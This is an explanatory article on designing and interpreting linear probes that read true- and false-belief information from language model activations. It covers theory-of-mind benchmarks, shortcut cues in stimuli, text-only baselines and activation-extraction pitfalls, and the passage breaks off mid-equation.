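# Linear probes for false and true belief in language models: design, splitting by stimulus, and interpretation

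## What a belief probe is and which labels it can be given

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network without changing the network. They give the network texts, record some of the numbers it computes while processing them, and test whether a weighted sum of those numbers can sort the texts into two groups. Researchers have used probes and similar methods to recover grammatical features, such as whether a word is plural, and the state of the board in the game Othello. A belief probe applies the method to short stories in which a character is right or wrong about something.

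Interest in such stories comes from psychology, where "theory of mind" means the ability to track what other people believe, want and intend. Tests of this ability on language models have given conflicting results. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review one study in which GPT-4 solved about as many false-belief tasks as six-year-old children, and another in which GPT-3.5 passed a standard task but failed a version in which the container in the story was transparent. A probe gives evidence about the computation that comes before the answers, which these test scores don't measure.

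### The false-belief task

Wimmer and Perner introduced the false-belief task in 1983 to find out at what age children understand other people's beliefs. A child watches a character put an object in one place and leave. Someone then moves the object, and the child has to show where the character will look for it. A child who points to the old place distinguishes where the object is from where the character thinks it is.

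Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used a version about a barista called Noor. A customer asks for oat milk, and Noor fills a pitcher with it. While she is busy, a coworker who did not hear the order replaces the oat milk with almond milk. The story has two possible endings: "Noor sees her coworker swapping the milk" or "Noor does not see her coworker swapping the milk". The first ending makes it the true-belief version, because Noor correctly believes the pitcher now holds almond milk, and the second makes it the false-belief version, because she still believes it holds oat milk.

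Experimenters need both versions. A reader who missed the swap would always answer "oat milk" and pass the false-belief version without understanding anything about Noor, while one who tracked only the pitcher would always answer "almond milk" and pass the true-belief version. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, therefore credited a model with success on a false-belief item only if it also answered the matching true-belief item correctly.

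Zhu and his coauthors put questions of this kind to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. It answered 95% of the true-belief questions correctly but only 33% of the false-belief ones. This failure has at least two possible explanations: the model may never have computed that the character missed the event, or it may have computed this but not used it in its answer. The answers alone don't show which happened, so Zhu and his coauthors examined the model's internal activations.

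### Activations and the probe

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward step processes the vector at each token separately. The attention step consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel and each produce a small vector. Every layer adds its output to a running vector at each token, called the residual stream.

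An activation is the vector that the model computes at a given layer and token. Information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so no activation at the word "Noor" in the first sentence can reflect a swap that happens three sentences later. Zhu and his coauthors recorded activations at the last token, where the whole text is available.

Take a model with 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, the dimensions of Qwen3.5-9B, one of the open models that Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, studied. At the final token of one story it yields 32 residual-stream activations, one per layer, with 4,096 numbers in each. A researcher normally fits a separate probe for each layer. The usual choice is logistic regression:

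$$\hat{y} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, $\mathbf{w}$ holds one weight for each number in it, and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ maps the score $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b$ to a value between 0 and 1, and $\hat{y}$ is the estimated probability that the text has the positive label. For example, with a three-number activation (0.4, 1.2, 0.3), weights (1, −0.5, 2) and $b = -0.1$, the score is 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.3. Since $\sigma(0.3)$ is about 0.57, the probe narrowly classifies the text as positive. The probe is linear in the sense that the points with a score of zero, where the probability is one half, form a flat boundary through the space of activations. For an activation of width 4,096, the probe has 4,097 numbers to fit, which are the 4,096 weights and $b$.

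The probe receives only the activation, not the story. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to judging from a brain scan alone whether someone believes a claim.

Researchers differ on which activations to read. Zhu and colleagues trained one probe per attention head in every layer, and *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) uses the same design for multimodal models. In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) chose the residual stream because it combines the contributions of the attention and feed-forward steps and feeds directly into the model's output. All of these probes work to some degree, but how well they work depends heavily on the layer and the label.

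### BigToM and the four rows

The Noor story comes from BigToM, a benchmark that Gandhi and colleagues built. Their causal template is a story outline with slots for the setting, what the character wants, what she first perceives, what she therefore believes, and an event that changes the state of the object. Two more slots hold alternative sentences, one in which the character perceives the event and one in which she does not. GPT-4 filled each slot with one sentence. In one completed story, a pearl diver called Mei spots an oyster that looks as if it holds a pearl, an octopus opens it and reveals that it is empty, and Mei either notices the octopus or does not.

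Gandhi and his coauthors composed test items from each completed outline by choosing which sentences to include. They used 25 such combinations, which they call conditions, for each of 200 outlines, so the benchmark has 5,000 items. The conditions vary, among other things, whether the story states the character's first belief outright, whether the question concerns a belief or an action, and whether the event matters (in one control, a musician starts playing while Noor makes the latte). Many items share a similar syntax, and Gandhi and his coauthors estimate that about 3% contain lapses of common sense.

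Each completed outline is one stimulus, a single underlying situation. Its two sentences about perceiving the event produce a true-belief version and a false-belief version. To adapt these versions for a probe, Zhu and colleagues dropped BigToM's question and added a bare statement under the heading "Belief". For Noor, the statement is either that the pitcher contains almond milk or that it contains oat milk. Each stimulus therefore has four rows, one for each combination of version and statement. A row is one text that the model processes, together with its activation and label.

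| Sentence about seeing | Statement appended | Condition label | Protagonist label | Oracle label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | True belief | True | True |
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | True belief | False | False |
| Noor does not see the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | False belief | False | True |
| Noor does not see the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | False belief | True | False |

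The condition label records which version of the story the row contains. The protagonist label records whether the statement matches what Noor believes, and the oracle label records whether it is true in the story, as an all-knowing spectator would judge it. The texts don't specify whose point of view the model should use to judge the statement, so the protagonist and oracle labels are two ways of marking the same four texts.

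In the table, changing only the sentence about what Noor saw flips the condition label but not the oracle label, and changing only the statement does the opposite. Either change flips the protagonist label, because that label records whether the statement matches Noor's belief, and her belief depends on what she saw.

Let $s = 1$ if Noor sees the swap and 0 if she does not, and let $a = 1$ if the statement names almond milk and 0 if it names oat milk. The condition label is $s$, the oracle label is $a$, and the protagonist label is "true" exactly when $s = a$. Suppose some weighted sum $us + va + b$ were positive on the two rows where the protagonist label is true and negative on the other two. The true rows require $u + v + b > 0$ and $b > 0$, which add up to $u + v + 2b > 0$. The false rows require $u + b < 0$ and $v + b < 0$, which add up to $u + v + 2b < 0$. These inequalities contradict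 each other, so no such sum exists. A linear probe can therefore read the protagonist label only where the activation contains more than $s$ and $a$ separately, such as a quantity that reflects whether they are equal. This may partly explain why Zhu and colleagues could read the oracle label from many heads but the protagonist label from few, although this is an inference they did not test.

Any two of the three labels determine the third, because the protagonist and oracle labels agree in true-belief rows and differ in false-belief rows. So when Zhu and colleagues trained another probe to sort rows into the four combinations of protagonist and oracle label, it was implicitly predicting the condition label too.

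A researcher who wants only the condition label can give the model each story without the statements. If she writes 100 stimuli in two versions each, with five paraphrases of every version, she has 100 × 2 × 5 = 1,000 rows, 500 for each condition label. Appending each statement in turn to every story would double this to 2,000 rows, with the protagonist and oracle labels each true in exactly half. Other datasets use different names for the same contrast. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) calls it "Knowledge State" and defines it by whether the character saw the object move.

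The condition label is the easiest to assign, and also the easiest to predict for the wrong reason. In the Noor story, a probe can predict it from the word "not" in the last sentence. Similar surface cues can also let a probe predict the other labels without detecting belief.

The protagonist and oracle labels must be assigned for a specific point in the story. "The pitcher contains oat milk" is true at the start and false at the end, and the labels in the table refer to the end. Bortoletto and colleagues tested a prompt that stated this explicitly. The labels are easy to confuse, and their own explanation of the prompt gets one wrong. It says that Noor believes the pitcher contains almond milk when she does not see the swap, but she should believe it contains oat milk.

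### Character belief, sentence truth and model belief

The word "belief" has several meanings in this literature. In work on hidden Markov models, which generate symbols while moving between states that an observer cannot see, a "belief state" is a probability distribution over those hidden states. The Noor story relates more closely to three questions that researchers often conflate: what a character believes, whether a sentence is true, and what the model itself believes.

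The protagonist label concerns what the character believes. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) isolates this belief with very short texts, in which Anna believes a cup is blue but it is actually red. The model must complete either a sentence about what Anna thinks or one that begins with "In fact". The paper also distinguishes asserted beliefs, which the text states outright, from derived ones, which the reader has to work out from what the character could see, such as Noor's belief after the swap.

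A label can also record whether a sentence is true, which need not involve a character. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on factual statements, such as claims that a city is in a certain country or that sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. Truth in this sense differs from likelihood. After the words "The city of Paris is not in", the model they examined gave "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. The oracle label resembles their label but concerns truth within a story, about things that need not exist. If a story placed Paris in Italy, "Paris is in Italy" would be true under the oracle label and false under Marks and Tegmark's.

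It is harder to say what would show that a model itself believes something. Some sceptics hold that a system trained only to predict the next word has no beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means, because tracking the truth may help with prediction, much as it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes one way this could happen. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, a model that separates the two predicts later text better. A one-layer toy model trained on such data learned to separate them.

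Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a direction must do more than separate true from false sentences to represent belief. They propose four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree. It should be accurate, coherent (it does not mark a sentence and its denial both as true), uniform (it works the same way across subjects), and used by the model in producing its output. Earlier truth probes fell short of these requirements. Marks and Tegmark note that one set failed on statements containing the word "not". Their own data cannot fully separate truth from model belief, because they chose statements that the models very probably understood. Where a model has learned a falsehood, the correct label would differ from the model's belief, if it has one.

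Zhu and colleagues nevertheless treat the oracle label as the model's own belief, and the 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* does the same in its summary of their work.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the model as the omniscient reader and takes the probe results to suggest that the model can tell the character's belief from its own. This reading has some merit because the model has processed the whole story, so if it has any view about the pitcher, that view is probably the oracle's.

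But the experimenters assigned the oracle label from the text of the story, so it would be the same even if the model had lost track of the milk. An internal representation also need not be a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that even minds with beliefs have other representational states, and that belief is the kind that is defective when untrue. Noor's pitcher is fictional, so a representation of almond milk in it cannot be right or wrong about a real pitcher. The representation seems more like what a reader keeps in mind while following the plot of a novel, though this comparison is an inference, not a result of any of these experiments. Steele and colleagues changed their models' answers about Anna's cup through interventions, but they take no position on whether the states they found count as the model's beliefs.

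## Writing stories that surface cues cannot sort

A classifier can separate false-belief stories from true-belief ones by a difference that has nothing to do with belief. In the Noor story, the word "not" is enough to tell them apart. Anyone who writes stories for a belief probe therefore has to find the features of the text that correlate with the label, and either remove them or counterbalance them by making them equally common under both labels.

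### Ullman's altered tasks

Michal Kosinski concluded from language models' answers to classic false-belief tasks that they could match nine-year-old children. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed details in two of Kosinski's stories so that the correct answers should change too. In one original story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket, and Mark moves it to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 solved both originals but kept giving the same answers after the changes.

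| Story | Alteration | GPT-3.5's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popcorn bag | None | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 99% |
| Popcorn bag | The bag is transparent | Chocolate | 95% |
| Popcorn bag | Sam cannot read | Chocolate | 98% |
| Popcorn bag | A friend whom Sam believes has told her about the popcorn | Chocolate | 97% |
| Popcorn bag | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate | 87% |
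| Cat | None | John thinks it is in the basket | 98% |
| Cat | Both containers are transparent (the basket is now a glass chest) | In the chest | 94% |
| Cat | The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around | On the basket | 97% |
| Cat | Mark phones John to tell him about the move | In the basket | 97% |
| Cat | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | In the basket | 99% |

Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average. A machine that gets a hundred small products right and then fails on 213 × 261 has probably not learned to multiply. He also had to correct an earlier draft because an accidental double space before one sentence had changed the model's preferred ending for another sentence about Sam from "popcorn" to "chocolate".

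Some researchers attribute the failures to missing common sense rather than to difficulty with belief. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-bag story step by step and found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. According to Keller and Eisenmann, many of the errors went away once the story stated this.

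Newer models do much better. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini on new stories that followed Ullman's principles, in case the originals had entered the training data. The models passed most of them. But in the moved-object story, all four still failed when the containers were transparent or "in" was changed to "on", except that GPT-5 got half marks on the transparent version. Claude's reasoning summary wrongly described one of these items as a "classic false belief task". With only two scored items per alteration, the result is suggestive at best.

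A model might well compute whether a story resembles the Sally-Anne story, the best-known version of the false-belief task. A probe trained on ordinary false-belief stories could detect that resemblance instead of the character's belief, and its score would look the same either way.

### How far language statistics go

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) asked how much of people's performance on the false belief task a system could learn from text alone. In one of their 12 scenarios, David leaves some wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. Each scenario has 16 versions, which combine four choices: whether David is present for the move, whether the last sentence is about where he "thinks" the wine is or where he goes to look for it, which place the text names first, and which it names last. Every passage names each place twice.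 For each of the 192 passages, Trott and colleagues compared the probabilities that 41 open-weight models gave to the two places.

David's presence reliably shifted the probabilities in 14 of the 41 models. On average, the models chose the right place 56.4% of the time. The best models reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. Trott and his coauthors then tried to predict the answers of 613 human participants from the models' probabilities. For every model, adding whether David was present improved the prediction, so none of the models fully accounted for the effect of his presence on people's answers.

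The verb gave a different result. Both people and models chose the original place more often after "David thinks" than after a sentence about where he looks. The human effect was in the middle of the models' range, so language statistics could fully explain this bias. Writers often use "thinks" for beliefs that are doubtful or wrong, and a model can learn that association without following the story. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave the same passages to 17 models and found that "thinks" raised accuracy on false-belief passages and lowered it on true-belief ones.

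Trott and colleagues did not test the strongest closed models, so they measured what these particular models learned from text, which may be less than a model can learn from it. But the verb effect alone shows that a single word can account for much of what looks like sensitivity to belief.

### Five cues and their repairs

A cue that helps a model answer a question does not always help a probe. Repeating the last-named place is a good way to answer a question about where the wine is, but the last-named place can't help a probe predict the condition label if both versions of the story name the places in the same order. The writer has to check each cue against the label the probe will receive.

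Take negation first. Suppose Tomas moves a key while Ines is nearby. "Ines sees the move" and "Ines does not see the move" form a faulty pair, because only false-belief stories contain "not". The repair is to state some false beliefs without a negation and some true beliefs with one:

- True belief: "Ines is watching him" or "Ines is not looking away".
- False belief: "Ines is looking away" or "Ines is not watching him".

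If all four wordings are equally common, "not" and "away" each occur in half the stories under each label. If "not" has a weight of $u$ and "looking away" a weight of $v$, with "watching him" as the zero point, the true-belief wordings score $0$ and $u+v$, and the false-belief wordings score $u$ and $v$. Subtracting each false-belief score from each true-belief score gives $-u$, $-v$, $v$ and $u$, which form pairs of equal size and opposite sign. So whatever the weights, a true-belief story is as likely to score above a false-belief one as below it.

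Verb endings can undo this balance. "Notices", "does not miss", "misses" and "does not notice" seem to follow the same design, but "notices" and "miss" occur only in true-belief stories, and "misses" and "notice" only in false-belief ones. Even in the repaired set, "not watching" occurs only in false-belief stories, so a classifier that counts pairs of adjacent words can still sort the stories.

The order of events is a subtler cue. In many classic stories, the character who sees the move leaves after it and the character who misses the move leaves before it:

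- True belief: Ines puts the key in the blue tin. Tomas moves it to the red tin. Ines goes out.
- False belief: Ines puts the key in the blue tin. Ines goes out. Tomas moves it to the red tin.

The two stories use the same words in a different order, so one ends with a person leaving and the other with a key in a red tin. A probe that reads the last token may only be detecting that difference. The writer can keep the events in one order and change only the clause about what Ines saw, or randomise the order independently of who saw what. Either way, both versions should end with the same neutral sentence.

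A probe could also predict the oracle label by checking whether the appended statement repeats the last-named state. In the Noor story, the coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk, so the last milk named is the one in the pitcher, and the oracle label is "true" exactly when the statement repeats it. If other BigToM stories follow this pattern, this may be another reason Zhu and colleagues could read that label from so many attention heads, though this is an inference. Half the stories could instead name the original state last, for example by having the coworker put almond milk in the pitcher in place of the oat milk.

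If a story names only one value, a model can answer questions about it by copying that value. This could happen if a writer made the true-belief version by leaving out the move, so that Tomas waters the plants while the key stays in the blue tin. The model could then answer every question about that version with "blue tin", and the red tin would appear only in false-belief stories. The move should therefore happen in both versions, and both should name the two tins equally often.

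Length reveals the label when only the false-belief version has an extra sentence, such as one that sends Ines out to take a phone call. The true-belief version can include the call too, at a point where it doesn't affect what she sees. Lengths are best compared in tokens, because the model processes text as tokens.

Stock phrases are easy to overlook because they sound natural. Kosinski's cat story contains the sentence "He doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away." If only the false-belief versions include such a line, a probe can separate the versions by that line alone. A probe can also use the verb to separate "Ines knows the key is in the red tin" from "Ines thinks the key is in the blue tin", because English speakers use "knows" only for what they take to be true. The simplest fix is to state no belief in either version. Spaces and punctuation are also worth checking,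 given Ullman's double space.

### Two painters and a cup

Steele and colleagues designed their stories to block several of these shortcuts. Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them painting. The model must complete a sentence about what colour Carol thinks the cup is. Every story names two distinct colours, so the model cannot simply copy the only colour in the text, and the order of the painters is random and independent of which one Carol sees.

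Steele and his coauthors read off a colour rather than a condition label, but their design suits the condition label very well:

| First coat | Second coat | Carol sees | The cup is | Carol thinks it is | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, blue | Ben, red | Anna only | Red | Blue | False belief |
| Anna, blue | Ben, red | Ben only | Red | Red | True belief |
| Ben, red | Anna, blue | Anna only | Blue | Blue | True belief |
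| Ben, red | Anna, blue | Ben only | Blue | Red | False belief |

Carol's belief is true when the painter she saw was the last to paint. Neither the painting order nor which painter she saw predicts the label on its own. All four stories contain exactly the same words, since "Carol sees Anna but not Ben" and "Carol sees Ben but not Anna" differ only in word order. A classifier that counts words must therefore give all four the same score.

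Randomising the order also lets the experimenter report accuracy separately for each order. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, chose the right colour in 87% of stories, but its accuracy was 28 percentage points higher when the painter Carol saw acted last than when that painter acted first. If the two orders were about equally common, the model was almost always right when that painter acted last and right about 72% of the time when that painter acted first. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a larger gap, of 60 to 70 points, on a task about moved objects and what one character thinks another believes. Three models of about seven billion parameters solved the cup stories in either order.

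Steele and colleagues take a large gap as a sign that the model repeats the last colour it has read. But in the cup stories, the last colour is also the cup's real colour, so a model that reported reality and ignored Carol would show the same gap. Some stories would have to mention the later coat of paint first to distinguish these two explanations.

One test for copying used stories about what one character thinks another believes. Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the model has to say what Anna thinks Ben thinks. A model with three billion parameters scored 0.28, well below the 0.50 expected from guessing between the two colours, because it tended to give the true colour. It scored 0.94 on a variant with only one colour. An experimenter using only the one-colour stories would have credited the model with an ability it almost entirely lacked.

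This control limits the stories to a few colours, short names and three templates. Steele and colleagues call the small range of templates a limitation.

### The running dataset

The worked numbers from here on come from an invented dataset that borrows the painters' design. It has 100 stimuli, each with its own characters, object and pair of places. In stimulus 1, two people handle a garden key, and Ines sees only one of them do it. The two places are shut, opaque tins, so she can't correct her belief by looking at them.

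| Stimulus | Paraphrase | Version | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | False belief | Tomas puts the garden key in the blue tin. Later Lea moves it to the red tin. Ines sees Tomas but not Lea. |
| 1 | 1 | True belief | Tomas puts the garden key in the blue tin. Later Lea moves it to the red tin. Ines sees Lea but not Tomas. |
| 1 | 2 | False belief | Lea moves the garden key to the red tin some time after Tomas has put it in the blue tin. Lea escapes Ines's notice, but Tomas does not. |
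| 1 | 2 | True belief | Lea moves the garden key to the red tin some time after Tomas has put it in the blue tin. Tomas escapes Ines's notice, but Lea does not. |

Five paraphrases of each version bring the total to 1,000 rows. Every row ends with the same extra sentence, "It is nearly six o'clock", so the last activation comes from the same word and punctuation mark in both versions.

The second paraphrase mentions the later move first. Two of the five paraphrases do this in half the stimuli, and three do in the other half, so 50 × 2 + 50 × 3 = 250 rows under each label use this order. The last-named tin therefore holds the key in only half the rows. The two versions of a paraphrase contain the same words, including any "not", and differ in length only when the model splits the names into different numbers of tokens.

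In the Noor story, the condition label also coincides with whether Noor saw the event. *False-Belief Tasks*, a web note on designing such stimuli, lists relying on an explicit sentence about who saw the move among the shortcuts to block. In the key stories, Ines sees one person in either version, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting that somebody saw something. It needs information about which move was last and whether she saw it.

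A probe may fail on harder stories because the model could not follow the plot, as small models often could not with the painted cup. The experimenter should therefore also ask the model where Ines thinks the key is and report its answers for both versions.

A data file should record how each row was made, along with its text. *mental spaces*, a collection of test sentences released by Steele, records each row's scenario and template, whether the clause order was random, and which controls apply. For the key stories, the essential columns are the stimulus number, version, paraphrase number, order of mention and label. Without the stimulus number, later users couldn't keep all the rows of one stimulus on the same side of a training split.

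### What paraphrases can and cannot do

Paraphrases vary the wording but keep the situation fixed. If Ines's story had only the first wording, a probe might depend on "but not" or on the rhythm of three short sentences. Using five wordings makes the result less likely to depend on any one phrase, and it shows whether the probe's score changes when only the wording does.

They don't add new situations. All ten rows of stimulus 1 involve Ines, a key and two tins, and if something about that story is odd, it is odd ten times. A standard formula for correlated observations shows how little the extra rows may contribute. If the errors on any two paraphrases of a version have a correlation of $\rho$, then five paraphrases carry as much information about average accuracy as

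$$\frac{5}{1+4\rho}$$

independent stories. With $\rho = 0$ this is five. With $\rho = 0.8$, a value chosen here for illustration, it is about 1.2, so the 500 false-belief rows would be worth about 119 independent stories. Trott and colleagues face the same limit with their 192 passages, which come from only 12 scenarios, and they recommend covering more scenarios in future work.

A paraphrase can also change the label by accident. "Ines sees Tomas near the tins" no longer implies that she saw what he did with the key. "Lea moves the key to the glass jar" gives Ines a chance to notice it later, as in Ullman's transparent containers. Language models write paraphrases quickly and are prone to such slips, so each rewording needs a check:

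1. Confirm by program that the text still contains every name, the object and both places.
2. Shuffle the rows, hide the labels, and ask several readers three questions: where the key is now, which of the two people Ines saw move it, and where she thinks it is.
3. Compare the answers with the intended ones, and rewrite or drop any paraphrase on which most readers disagree with the label. If one version of a paraphrase goes, its partner has to go too, or the balance of words is lost.

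The three questions help locate the fault in a story. If readers know where the key is but disagree about whom Ines saw, the sentence about seeing is unclear. One reader is too few, because people in the study by Trott and colleagues were wrong about one time in six on correctly labelled stories. If three readers were each right 82.7% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority would be right about 92% of the time. A language model can check the stories first, but the question should not rely on "thinks" alone, because that word biases models towards false-belief answers.

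### The text-only baseline

A writer who has dealt with five known cues may still have missed another, and published datasets suggest that this happens often. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) audited eight theory-of-mind datasets and found shortcuts in four. In one of the four, Hi-ToM, always naming the place where the object was when a certain character left the scene gave 95% accuracy, and 99% on the questions with the most layers of belief about belief.

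They found such rules by showing a language model a small sample of stories and asking it to propose shortcuts. They then wrote each proposal as a simple program and ran it on other stories from the dataset. They counted a rule as a shortcut if it beat guessing, or always giving the most common answer, by at least 0.2.

For word overlap and length, Zhong and colleagues used mutual information, which measures how far knowing a feature $Z$ reduces the uncertainty about the label $Y$:

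$$I(Z;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid Z)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label, or how uncertain it is before the feature is known, and $H(Y\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Dividing the difference by $H(Y)$ gives a score from 0 to 1. If "not" occurred in 80% of false-belief stories and 20% of true-belief ones, its score would be about 0.28. Zhong and his coauthors averaged the scores over features and flagged datasets with an average of 0.15 or more. But one perfect cue among ten useless features would average only about 0.1, below the threshold, so for a belief dataset it is safer to look at each feature separately.

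*ToMATO (2025)*, another theory-of-mind benchmark paper, tested whether individual words were associated with correct answers. The same test works for condition labels. Suppose a word occurs in 100 stories, and 60 of them are false-belief stories. The share is 0.6, compared with 0.5 expected by chance, and the standard error is 0.05, so $z = 2$. This is just past the usual cut-off of 1.96. About one in twenty common words with no real link to the label would also cross that cut-off by chance.

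The most direct check for a belief probe is to train a second classifier on the text alone. The simplest kind uses a bag of words, which counts how often each vocabulary word occurs in a text and ignores word order. This classifier should use the same labels and the same training and test stimuli as the probe, and logistic regression is again a sensible choice. The probe has to score higher than this classifier on the same test stories.

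The bag-of-words classifier can reach 100% accuracy on the Noor sentences by using the word "not", so even a perfect probe score on them would not be evidence about belief. On the key stories the classifier should score exactly 50%, because both versions of every paraphrase contain the same words. A higher score means there is an error, and the words with the largest weights usually reveal it. For example, a language model may have rewritten one paraphrase of each false-belief version and added the word "unaware".

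Counting pairs of adjacent words as well catches phrases such as "not watching". A more demanding baseline uses sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a separate language model computes to summarise a text. These can capture word order and some meaning, so a good score is harder to interpret, because the embeddings may encode what Ines saw. If the embedding baseline does as well as the probe, the stories may still be sound, but the probe's success gives no reason to think that the model under study represents anything about belief that a general-purpose text encoder doesn't.

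## Recording activations and fitting the probe

The experimenter runs each row of the story dataset through the model and stores some of the resulting activations. In a 32-layer model, a 40-token story yields 1,280 activation vectors from the residual stream alone. The choice of which to keep affects what a probe can detect.

### Which token to read

The simplest place to record activations for the condition label is the last token of the story, which in the key stories is the full stop after "It is nearly six o'clock". But nothing at that point requires the model to represent Ines's belief. The model is predicting how the text continues, and it may work out what Ines thinks only when a later sentence mentions her. A probe's failure at the full stop is therefore weak evidence that the model can't compute her belief.

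Rows with protagonist or oracle labels must end with a statement, such as "The key is in the red tin", and the statement's own words may dominate the activation. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2 models, activations at a statement's last word sometimes varied mainly with the word itself, so that statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false. They instead used activations at the punctuation mark after the statement.

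They chose that place because of a patching experiment, which swaps activations between two runs of a model. Their prompt gave two worked examples and then a claim to judge, either that Toronto is in Canada or that Chicago is in Canada. They copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one at a time, and measured how far each moved the answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Three groups of activations mattered: those over the city's name, those over the end of the statement and its full stop, and those at the end of the prompt. The same test would work for Ines, with the two versions of a paraphrase as the two runs, provided the experimenter uses only training stimuli.

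Activations at the end of the prompt, where the model answers, may already reflect the answer. When Marks and Tegmark applied the model's output step directly to these activations, the top-ranked words were forms of "true". On a prompt that ends "Ines thinks the key is in the", a probe could likewise be detecting the model's next word. If the key always moved from a blue tin to a red one, "blue" would be the right answer in every false-belief story, and a probe could predict the condition label from that word alone. The running dataset makes this much harder by giving each stimulus its own pair of places.

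A linear probe can fail almost completely if the token is poorly chosen. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tried to decode DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions from its activations. A linear probe reached 31.85% accuracy at its best layer, while an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, reached 87.98%. The same attention probe trained on random labels reached 28.24%, so its extra flexibility doesn't explain the gap. The paper concludes that the model does not represent its answer at every token.

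### Which site and which layer

The residual stream combines the output of every layer so far, while a single attention head's output contains only that head's contribution to the token in one layer. In a layer of width 4,096 with 32 heads, each head's output has 128 numbers.

Probing individual attention heads helps locate information within a model. Zhu and colleagues could read the protagonist label well from only a few heads in Mistral-7B, a group in the middle layers with over 80% validation accuracy. In the multimodal model LLaVA-Next-Video, *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* identifies head 15 of layer 28 as sensitive to both the protagonist and the oracle label. But a probe on a single head can miss a label that depends on several heads together. The best head's score is also more likely to be high by chance than the best layer's, because there are many more heads to choose from.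 Bortoletto and colleagues count 5,120 heads in Llama-2-70B, compared with 80 layers.

The residual stream accumulates information across layers. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) points out that a high probe score at one layer may therefore come from information that a much earlier layer wrote. The paper looks instead for the layer where the average probe score on positive examples rises most steeply. That layer is a better guide to where the information enters the stream than the layer with the highest score, though only an intervention can show that the model uses the information.

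Layer numbers also need care, because the widely used Hugging Face library returns 33 hidden states for a 32-layer model. Entry 0 is the token's vector before any layer has acted on it. Every key story ends with the same token, so in a model that adds no position information at this stage, entry 0 is identical in all 1,000 rows. A probe trained on entry 0 can therefore do no better than chance, and a score above chance means there is an error in the extraction.

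The last entry can differ from the others in scale. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) found that the library had already applied the model's final normalisation step to that entry. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average length of an activation fell from 393 at layer 27 to 273 at layer 28, the last layer.

### A duplicated start token

Yen also describes an extraction error that changed a result. In the experiment, models split a biography into single claims and sometimes "corrected" a date. Yen trained a probe on other texts that contradict what a model knows, and tested whether the probe could detect these corrections.

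Many models take input that begins with one special start token. A chat template, which wraps a prompt in conversation markers, may already insert this token. Yen's code then tokenized the templated prompt as if it were plain text, which added a second start token on models such as Mistral. With the duplicate token, the probe's AUC on Mistral-7B-Instruct was 0.534, with a confidence interval of 0.48 to 0.59. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would give 0.5, which is within this interval.

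After the fix, the AUC and the layer selected by the procedure both changed. Yen does not interpret the new score, because nobody measured how well uninformative directions do on Mistral. So nobody knows whether the bug hid a real effect, but the earlier chance-level result came from a model reading malformed input.

Two checks catch most errors of this kind. First, the experimenter can print the first few tokens of several rows and confirm that each row has one start token. Second, they can convert the token at each recorded position back into text. In the key stories, all 1,000 of these tokens should be full stops. Some will be padding instead if the software has padded shorter texts at the end and the code reads the padding.

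### Logistic regression and the difference of means

Logistic regression usually comes with an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. The fitting procedure minimises

$$\tfrac12\|\mathbf{w}\|^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_i+b)}\right)$$

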